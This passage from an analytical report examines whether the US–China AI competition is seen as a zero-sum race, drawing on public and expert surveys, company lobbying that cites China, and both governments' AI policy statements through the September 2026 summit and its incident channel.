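Two more polls appeared within two weeks of each other in September 2026. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes one by Politico, and *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports the other. The table shows what respondents had to weigh against caution in each poll.

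| Poll | Cost of caution, or the alternative to it | For caution | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Slower development | 86% | 9% |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Slower development | 80% | 9% |
| Narrative Strategies, June 2026 | Moving quickly to lead the world | 68% | 25% |
| TIME, June 2024 | Outpacing China to gain a decisive advantage | 50% | 23% |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Possibly losing the lead to China | Majority | Minority |
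| Goddard, September 2026 | Possibly falling behind other countries | Split | Split |

Support for caution on AI is highest when poll questions present delay as the only drawback. It tends to be lower when the question mentions leading in AI. Politico's respondents were divided over slowing down at the risk of falling behind, even though 63% of them saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. These gaps can't be attributed entirely to wording, because the polls were run by different firms, with different respondents and at different times. To measure the effect of wording, a pollster would have to split one sample randomly in half and ask both halves the same question, mentioning China to only one.

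How a poll defines the cautious option also matters. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the careful approach meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, which would appeal to people worried about China. The cautious option that won 50% in the table was for the United States to use its advantage in the AI race to stop any country from building a powerful system without safety restrictions and testing, which favors safety but hardly means giving up the lead. In the same poll, 63% wanted to make it illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries such as China.

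In the Human Artistry Campaign's poll, guardrails and copyright protection were each more popular than the view that America should lead China in technology, but respondents could support all three, so the result doesn't show a trade-off. An independent poll found a similar order of priorities. The AP-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026 (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half considered innovation that important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with countries such as China. The sponsor's interest therefore doesn't explain the campaign's result, though it may explain why the campaign wanted to publish it.

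Republicans put more weight on competition than Democrats do in most of these polls, but they don't generally oppose caution. In the Narrative Strategies poll, 62% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats chose moving carefully. Swartz reports that more Republicans favoured stricter AI rules than opposed them, even when the question mentioned the possibility of losing the lead to China.

A majority that would accept losing the lead seems to prefer defeat to disaster, the reverse of "Better dead than Red". But some voters may instead doubt that rules would slow American companies down. And people who think China is already ahead, as 36% did in Pew's survey, can't see much harm in giving up a lead they believe their country has lost.

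These questions also concern what the United States should do alone. A voter who wants the country to slow down if China does, and to race otherwise, has no way to say so. That position is sensible in a stag hunt, so a poll that leaves it out can't show how many people would support a mutual pause.

Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher interviewed by Ortutay and Sanders, came close to rejecting the logic of the race. She couldn't understand why Chinese competition should stop Americans from being more humane about AI than just saying, "Well, they're doing it, so we have to do it."

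### An experiment on arguments about an arms race

Polls like these can't show whether race framing changes anyone's mind. The early test of that is Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, who put an experiment into a survey of 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more, and the others read one of three messages:

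- **Nationalist:** the United States should invest much more to stay ahead, with a quotation from a leaked memo that compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- **War risk:** a race could lead both countries to deploy military AI they can't control, with Elon Musk's warning that competition over AI was the likeliest cause of a third world war.
- **Common humanity:** the same dangers, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who also thought that well-managed AI could benefit the world.

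Respondents then said how far they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

| Message | Invest: agree | Invest: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
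| War risk | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Only the war-risk message had a clear effect, and only on military investment. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of the same study, the message reduced agreement by 27%. This seems to be the relative fall in the average answer, which dropped from about 0.61 to 0.45 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The share of people who agreed fell by just 3 percentage points, while the share who disagreed rose by 6.

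Even this effect is somewhat doubtful. The common-humanity message described the dangers of a race in the same words as the war-risk message but did not reduce support for military investment. Musk's mention of a world war may have made the difference, or Hawking's hopeful ending may have cancelled out the fear. But the result could also be luck, because testing three messages on two policies gave six chances for a result to look significant.

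Respondents' views on military investment were almost unrelated to their views on cooperation that gave up American advantages. The correlation between the answers was −0.05, where 0 would mean that the answers were unrelated and −1 that people who favoured one policy always opposed the other to the same degree. About half of respondents accepted such cooperation, which someone who saw AI as strictly zero-sum should have rejected.

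The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* gives the correlation for each group. It was strongest among respondents who read the war-risk message, but at −0.12 it was still very weak. This suggests that a few of them had begun to see a conflict between the policies. Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which would hide part of any real conflict. Others may have thought that a country can arm and negotiate at the same time, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

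On average, Zhang and Dafoe's respondents gave a 48% chance that the two countries could work together to make AI safe and aligned with human values, and a 40% chance that they could prevent AI surveillance from violating privacy.

Because the control group also read about an arms race, the experiment compares arguments among people who have already heard the race framing and doesn't test the framing itself. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, although public awareness of AI has grown greatly since 2018. A better version would include a group that read about AI with no mention of a race, and would ask whether an advance in China would leave Americans better or worse off. It could then show whether the word "race" changes people's answers to that question as well as which policies they support.

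### China and other countries

The best international evidence comes from a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, reported by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and worked at either the national or the international level. Because these features varied at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

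In the seven countries combined, people chose a proposal 12 percentage points more often if it aimed at safety. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much.

| Country | Safety or innovation? | National or international? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, Germany | Safety, strongly | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | No clear preference |
| Brazil, South Africa | Safety | International |
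| India | Safety, modestly | International |
| China | No clear preference (*p* = 0.072) | National |

The two leading AI powers were the only countries whose people did not prefer international regulation. This fits Snidal's argument, which implies that the two countries that dominate a technology should be the most concerned about relative gains. Lundgren and Tallberg also connect the result to research finding that people's preferences on trade and the environment reflect their country's competitive position. But with only two leading powers in the sample, other explanations are hard to exclude. For example, Chinese respondents might have preferred national regulation because they trust their own government. Also, none of the proposals mentioned a rival or the loss of a lead.

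People preferred international regulation more strongly for military AI than for AI in the workplace or policing. This is surprising if Powell is right that relative gains matter most where a lead could become military force, because that might make people wary of sharing control. Perhaps people see danger from other countries' weapons as a reason for common rules, which would be a positive-sum response to a military threat.

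In 11 of the 15 countries Public First polled, people were more likely to see China than the United States as the leader in the AI race. These countries included close American allies such as Canada, France and the United Kingdom. The United States came out ahead only at home and in Japan, India and Vietnam. In Germany, 23% thought the United States was dominant. Public First did not poll in China, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*.

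Pew's question about leading in AI seems to have no Chinese equivalent. The nearest evidence is about national ambition in general. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* reports that 90% of people in China wanted their country to play an active role in world affairs in 2025, compared with 60% of Americans. An Edelman survey described in Semafor's *China’s trust of AI is higher than the US’* (2025) found that 54% of people in China embraced greater use of AI, compared with 17% in the United States. One survey of elite Chinese students, published by the Jamestown Foundation, found less support for pausing AI development than American polls had. People can want their country to play an active role in the world and be enthusiastic about AI while wanting everyone to gain, so none of these findings show whether the Chinese public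 sees AI as zero-sum.

### Whether opinion is changing

Pew has asked about the importance of leading in AI only once, so its figure can't show a trend. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), which summarizes a follow-up survey of 3,152 adults in June 2026, covers AI use, trust and jobs but gives no new figure for leadership, so it doesn't provide a trend either. Change Research has come closest to repeating a question on the trade-off between stricter rules and competitiveness. In March 2025, a majority of its 2,299 respondents preferred stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive globally. In April 2026, a majority still preferred stricter rules even if they meant losing the lead over China. The March 2025 respondents also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress when they weren't asked to choose between those goals and stricter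 rules.

The public has clearly become more pessimistic about AI itself. Public First found that the share of Americans who expected AI to make society better fell from 39% in 2024 to 31% in 2026, while the share who expected it to make society worse rose from 34% to 40%. Gallup (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. People who think AI is harmful have less reason to want a race, but they could also become more afraid of what a rival might do with it.

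A majority of Americans have also come to favour cooperation and engagement with China, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025). *Popular support* (Zhang, 2025), an article in a Chinese state magazine, gives the Council's figures as 53% in 2025 and 40% a year earlier. The question was about China in general, not AI. The shift came from Democrats and independents, while Republicans continued to favour limiting China's rise.

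## What leaders and experts believe, and what they gain by saying it

Officials and company leaders will have more say than the public over whether to race, but researchers know much less about their views. No published survey appears to have asked serving US or Chinese officials whether they see AI as zero-sum. Researchers have instead questioned students, former officials, foreign policy experts and AI scientists, and have usually asked them a slightly different question.

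### Students at China's top universities

In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, many of whose graduates go on to influential careers, whether they agreed that "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". Most (60.7%) disagreed, 25.7% agreed, and the rest were neutral or unsure.

Corvino and Li conclude that most students think cooperation is necessary for safe AI. Students who expected AI to be dangerous with or without cooperation would have given the same answer, but there were probably few of them, since only 17% thought AI could threaten the human race and 80% expected it to do more good than harm.

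It is harder to know how candid the students were. Their answers were anonymous, but they had to submit their WeChat IDs to be paid. Corvino and Li point out that the Chinese government also favours cooperation, so supporting it was the safe answer. The question was also about safety, not who gains from AI, so a student could want the two countries to work together on preventing accidents and still expect whichever built superintelligence first to keep the gains.

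### American practitioners and experts

The closest American equivalent is a survey by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, of 111 national security practitioners, 87% of whom worked or had worked for the US government. Asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. 54% expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 61% wanted arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. In written answers, respondents more often saw an opportunity to prevent a conflict than to win one, though a vocal minority insisted that the real advantage lay in American primacy.

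The researchers also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. The most common answer, given by 35% of respondents, was less than 1%. But 12% set the limit at 20% or higher, so some officials may well be as tolerant of risk as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang feared.

The best-publicized result needs more caution. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), which announced the survey, reported that a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate. That majority was 61% of the 56 people who gave definite answers about both the risk and the level they would tolerate, or about 34 of the 111 respondents. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to ban superintelligence, supported the survey.

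Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, came closer to asking about the winner's advantage. They surveyed 362 foreign policy experts for the Council on Foreign Relations between April and June 2026. 46% of the experts expected that only two or three actors would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, and 54% expected that dozens would. Only 10% gave an answer near the middle of the scale. Younger experts were more likely to expect concentration, with 61% of those aged 35 to 49 expecting it, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over.

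Neither answer is a winner-take-all view, since two countries could share the lead for decades. In a summary of the same survey, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that 68% expected productivity gains to go mainly to advanced economies or a few private actors. That forecast is about who will be left out, and it doesn't settle whether the United States and China could both do well.

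Surveys of experts may also understate how threatened officials feel. *The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston, 2026) reports a December 2022 survey of 1,270 American foreign policy experts about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of foreign infrastructure projects. The 255 policymakers among them, who had served under George W. Bush, Barack Obama or Trump in his first term, rated the initiative 0.8 to 1.1 points more threatening, on a scale from 0 to 6, than academics, think tank researchers or the public did. In the Council on Foreign Relations survey, only 12% of those who gave their sector worked in national government.

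Lin and Ralston also tested whether Chinese diplomacy could reassure these experts. Some read that China's foreign minister had called the programme "a non-zero-sum enterprise that generates benefits for all". Others read that China was waiving or restructuring African debts, or that American criticism was hypocritical, and a control group read none of these. No message reassured the policymakers, and the one about hypocrisy made them feel slightly more threatened. Reading about debt relief, which costs China money, lowered the think tank researchers' ratings by half a point. The message about mutual gains had a similar effect on Republicans, security specialists and East Asia specialists among the experts.

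The experiment divided 255 policymakers among four groups, so it could have missed a modest effect. It also concerned ports and railways, which are easier to share than a decisive strategic advantage. Still, it suggests that a Chinese speech about shared benefits from AI would change few minds in Washington.

Surveys of China specialists have often left out AI. For *Surveying the Experts* (2026), Lin, Hart and colleagues asked 79 former American officials and China experts 17 questions in December 2025. The published results cover tariffs, rare earths and Taiwan but include no question about AI.

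For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to discuss AI that improves itself and interviewed the 25 who accepted. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep the most capable systems for their own use. In 12 interviews, researchers said companies would do this to protect a competitive advantage. But a startup founder thought competition would force companies to release their models, because companies "need to and want to win against each other" and must earn revenue and satisfy investors.

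### What company leaders say

According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI argue that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. In July 2023, Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that pausing American development would only "hand over its power" to adversaries with different values. Altman said in December 2024 that "The United States has got to lead in A.I. innovation." Aschenbrenner made the same case in his 2024 essay, warning that China "isn't at all out of the game yet".

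Someone can favor racing to build advanced AI and still believe in sharing its benefits. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the "entente strategy" in Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under this strategy, democracies would advance quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies. Countries that refused would face a superior AI-enabled military. The gains would be large enough to share, but the winning democracies would decide who got them and on what terms. A government in Beijing that expected to lose power under those terms would have no reason to see the offer as positive-sum.

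Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has both courted China and warned about it. In 2016 he jogged around Tiananmen Square, which Transformer calls a publicity stunt to win over the Chinese government. In April 2018 he told the Senate that restricting facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In an August 2026 essay, *The future is for everyone*, he stressed "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues.

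Most of the people who reject the race framing outright work outside the companies. For example, *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) disputes that AI has "a single finish line and a single victor", because the United States and China are taking different paths. The chipmaker Nvidia accepts the competition but wants a different approach, calling export controls "misguided" and saying America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". In China, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, so American executives' claims about their competitors' ambitions have some basis.

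### The China argument in lobbying

Companies have often cited China when asking for contracts or relief from regulation. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper ad telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". The ad linked to a letter with a five-point plan.

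In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Much of his evidence comes from what companies told the Trump administration in March 2025, as it prepared its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission and found that the company invoked China to support every proposal.

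The argument that restraining American technology companies would help China is older than ChatGPT. The AI Now Institute, which favours stronger regulation of technology companies, points to the notes Zuckerberg brought to his 2018 hearing. A photograph of them shows the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021, twelve former senior security officials signed a letter warning that antitrust bills could hurt the United States in its technology race with China. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

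Companies that cite the same rival often ask for different things:

| Company | What it wanted | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Looser copyright limits and a voluntary federal framework | Cheaper training data and fewer rules |
| Google | A federal law overriding state laws on advanced AI | One set of rules |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports | Chinese competitors with less computing power |
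| Nvidia | Looser controls on chip exports | Sales to China |
| Palantir and Scale AI | A larger Pentagon budget for AI | Military contracts |

Anthropic and Nvidia disagree about whether selling chips to China helps or harms America, and each favours the policy that suits its own business. This suggests that commercial interests influence how companies describe the race, though it doesn't show that anyone is lying. Nvidia's executives may sincerely think it is safer for China to depend on American chips than to build its own, but they also have a strong incentive to believe it.

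Some of the lobbying is also misleading about China. AI Now notes that people have opposed American privacy and antitrust laws by saying Chinese companies face no such limits, even though China has passed data protection laws and fined Alibaba and Tencent. The companies' opponents could challenge this argument without proving anything about motives.

The critics have interests and connections too. Abiri teaches at Peking University. Transformer discloses that its main funder once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Its article criticizes both companies, so these ties, if anything, make its criticism more credible.

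### The case that they mean it

Transformer accepts that some people who warn of a race are "true believers with legitimate concerns", and its history of the 2022 chip export controls supports this. The people behind the controls included Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to human survival at Oxford, and others who had worked at a Georgetown research centre. The controls reduced what American chipmakers could sell, and an association representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft later opposed strengthening them. Lobbying for profit therefore can't fully explain American policy.

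Officials also stressed China when they weren't speaking on the record. Amadori and colleagues cite an Axios article from January 2025 about background conversations with President Biden's senior staff. These officials had concerns about ethics and job losses, but they were "unusually blunt in private" that their priority was to keep China from getting ahead. This is weaker evidence than an internal memo because they were talking to journalists, but they had less to gain from saying it anonymously than in a speech.

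Officials can sincerely believe a forecast they heard from a company with a motive to make it, so their sincerity is not evidence that the forecast is right. Some respondents in Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey complained that the government has no independent capacity to evaluate AI and depends on what the industry tells it. One wrote that companies manipulate the definitions of AGI and superintelligence "to create hype for investment".

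### Chinese scholars who reject the race

Some Chinese scholars say the race framing is a mistake. In *Beyond the AI Race*, written for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Xiao argues that AI still depends on supply chains, researchers and open-source software in many countries. She thinks talk of a race rewards speed over safety and leads each side to see the other's precautions as hostile. She also warns that a government might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack and would have little time to check.

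China has a motive to encourage the view that AI is not a race. Its best models are some months behind America's, and its shortage of computing power is much worse, so it gains more than America does from open research and free trade in chips. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, written before a planned visit by Trump, Xiao criticizes Washington's language of "winning the AI race" and mentions export controls in the same passage. If Americans stopped thinking of AI as a race, they might also relax those controls.

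But the cooperation Xiao proposes in *Beyond the AI Race* would do little to help China catch up. She suggests technical exchanges on evaluating AI safety, joint exercises, shared terminology and a way to communicate about AI incidents. None of these requires the United States to hand over chips or models, although exchanges on testing could reveal some of what each side's systems can do. She also says the two countries can keep competing. An American official could therefore accept an incident hotline without trusting Xiao's motives, because it would help both sides even if each wanted to win.

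Chinese writers also use the language of rivalry. Abiri quotes the computer scientist Wen Gao, who wrote in the state newspaper *People's Daily* in February 2025 that AI was the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". Gao was addressing a Chinese audience, whereas Xiao's essays are in English and discuss American policy. Two authors are too few to show that Chinese scholars say different things at home and abroad, but systematically comparing what the same people publish in each language could test this.

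The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* reports that a Chinese expert said at a dialogue in Tokyo that the idea of AGI was not driving Party policy. Jervis's analysis of reassurance suggests that a country that wanted its rival to relax would say this whether or not it was true.

Spending is harder to fake than public statements. Transformer reports that China's Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But low spending could reflect a lack of money and chips rather than a lack of ambition. A better test would be whether Chinese companies still spent comparatively little on AGI once they could buy all the chips they wanted.

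### Telling belief from strategy

Sincere and insincere speakers would change what they say for different reasons. Proof that China was holding back might persuade a sincere believer, but someone who uses the threat from China to win contracts has no reason to stop until it no longer works.

A statement is evidence of sincerity only if a sincere speaker is more likely to make it than a strategic one. Suppose a chief executive is equally likely to be sincere or strategic. Either kind would give a patriotic speech to Congress, so the speech leaves the probability of sincerity at 50%. Suppose also that 40% of sincere executives would turn away profitable Chinese customers, but only 10% of strategic ones would. An executive who turns them away is then 80% likely to be sincere. One who keeps them is still 40% likely to be sincere, so keeping them is only weak evidence of insincerity.

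Private documents can help show what leaders believe if they weren't written to persuade anyone. Zuckerberg's notes are weaker evidence because he prepared them for a public hearing. Private statements can also be meant to persuade. Transformer, citing the *New Yorker*, describes a private 2017 meeting in which Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for public money, saying his company would need billions of dollars to compete. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Internal forecasts and security budgets would be more informative, especially if the people who wrote them never expected outsiders to read them.

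Security spending is also evidence of what companies believe, because it is costly. A company that believed China could use a stolen model to dominate the world should be willing to pay a great deal to protect it. Yet AI companies' security generally falls well short of what would stop a determined state. This suggests the companies are less worried about China than they sound. But they might also fear that an American competitor would overtake them if they slowed down to improve security.

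Aschenbrenner has backed his forecast with an investment fund that reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund is good evidence that he expects an enormous expansion of AI, but weaker evidence about his view of China, because those investments could pay off even if China never joined the race. It also gives him a financial reason to persuade others that the expansion is urgent.

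Statements against interest are the easiest evidence for outsiders to check. Support for strict export controls would mean more from Nvidia than from Anthropic. A Chinese scholar who wanted Beijing to let foreign inspectors into its data centres would be more convincing than one who wanted Washington to sell more chips.

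## How the US and Chinese governments have described AI since 2017

Governments have as much reason as companies to describe AI in ways that serve their interests, but outsiders can compare what governments say with the rules they make. Since 2017, the United States and China have each described AI as a contest in some documents and a shared danger in others. Their cooperative statements have seldom reduced the competition between them.

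### From China's 2017 plan to the chip controls

In July 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to be the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It admitted that China lagged behind developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It also proposed working with other countries on AI law and safety, so the plan left room for joint gains as well as competition.

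The State Council had made AI one of eleven priorities in its "Internet Plus" policy of July 2015. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. That October, the Obama White House published reports on the future of AI. These two events came shortly before the plan, but they can at most have strengthened an ambition the State Council already had. The State Council wrote that the major developed countries were treating AI as a strategy for competitiveness and security.

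American officials then cited the Chinese plan. In 2018, Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and said it took seriously China's ambition to become the world leader in AI. It wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips, but it did not see the contest as entirely zero-sum. It also recommended talks with China on crisis stability, and a Chinese and Russian commitment that only humans could authorize the use of nuclear weapons.

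The US goal became more zero-sum in September 2022. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. A country that wants the largest possible lead loses whenever its rival advances, while one that wants a fixed lead can accept its rival's progress as long as it makes the same progress itself.

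Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Officials gave military and human rights reasons. One of them, Thea Kendler, also said China "seeks to become a world leader in artificial intelligence by 2030", which was the goal of the 2017 plan.

This was a change in conduct as well as words. Chinese progress in chipmaking may have contributed to it. In July 2022, analysts had found that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making more advanced chips than many people thought it could. A scare about chatbots can't explain the change, because OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until almost eight weeks after it. A new president can't fully explain it either, since the first Trump administration had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from much American technology.

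### Shared dangers, tighter controls

The next change in language did follow a safety scare. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and in May hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They agreed that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that international cooperation was the best way to deal with many of its risks.

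The declaration was not binding. Two weeks before the summit, the United States extended its chip controls to cover chips Nvidia had designed to stay just within the 2022 limits. The next day, Xi Jinping presented a Global AI Governance Initiative, in which China opposed "forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI. Both governments could sincerely fear an AI catastrophe and still disagree about who should have the chips.

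According to the White House, Biden and Xi affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima in November 2024. The two governments had held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva that May, but no second round had followed.

The Lima statement required little of the United States, which had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy to keep a human "in the loop". It was a bigger step for China, which had not publicly made this commitment before, but neither government offered a way to check that the other was keeping it. Sixteen days later, the Biden administration tightened its chip export controls again and extended them to the fast memory that AI chips need. China responded the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have military and electronic uses.

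### DeepSeek and a change of president

According to many accounts, DeepSeek turned American AI policy towards a race with China. The Chinese company released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office. A week later, alarm about the model cut Nvidia's market value by nearly $600 billion in a day, and Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

Given the dates, the change of president is a better explanation for the new language than DeepSeek is. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day in office. On 23 January, four days before the market fell, he signed another order, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

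DeepSeek may have had more influence on what the administration did next. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In July it encouraged American companies to develop open-weight models, the kind that had made DeepSeek famous. But that month it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again. China had restricted exports of rare earth magnets, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the chip sales were part of the deal to get them. If Lutnick was right, the administration gave up some of the US lead in AI in exchange for magnets.

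Nine days after Nvidia announced that it would resume chip sales to China, the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. The plan described the United States as being in "a race to achieve global dominance" and compared this to the space race. According to the plan, whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". This is close to a winner-take-all view, although the plan called for America's allies to win too.

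Three days later, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. The plan described AI as a potential "international public good". Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. China was probably not responding to Washington, since the conference is annual and governments rarely write such plans in three days.

China's language had become much less competitive since 2017, but China was also addressing a different audience. The Communist Party's October 2025 proposals for the country's next five-year plan, which were mainly for a domestic audience, called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. Comparing only the 2017 plan with the Shanghai plan would therefore exaggerate China's change of view.

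### The September 2026 summit

Trump and Xi first agreed to hold government talks on AI during Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists in technology relations were uncertain how much the new channels would achieve.

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York to discuss trade and AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry described the AI talks at that round of trade negotiations as the two countries' "first dialogue" on the subject, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The talks began before Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit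 that week.

At the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". Trump said they could achieve a great deal if they focused on their "common interests". But earlier that day he had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this to mean that he still opposed guardrails. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

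That would be a good reason to reject limits that applied only to the United States, but it is a weaker argument against limits on both countries. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the leading country often has more reason to pause than the one behind. Xi also had something to gain from talking about safety, since China was trying to persuade the United States to relax its chip controls.

The two governments published their results separately, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

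| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| For emergencies | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American title doesn't limit the talks to AI that far exceeds human abilities. Berkowitz reported for Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text still called the technology AI, a trivial difference that nevertheless shows how two governments can give different accounts of the same agreement.

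The incident channel resembles the one Xiao proposes. It could keep either government from mistaking an AI malfunction for an attack, if that government believed the other's warning. But Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the working groups it set up because they could keep disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders would jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

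In the weeks before the summit, prominent people in technology and politics had been calling for stricter AI rules. The leaders had already agreed on the dialogue in May, so these calls can't have started it, but they may have made an incident channel more attractive. Trade bargaining probably mattered too. In *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), an analysis of the May summit, the think tank CSIS judged that Beijing wanted to gain time and prevent new tariffs and export controls. Bessent was handling both trade and AI for the United States.

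### Whether the dialogue met in November

It is unclear whether the dialogue met as planned. On 10 November Bessent said that Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share AI testing methods and set up the alert channel. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

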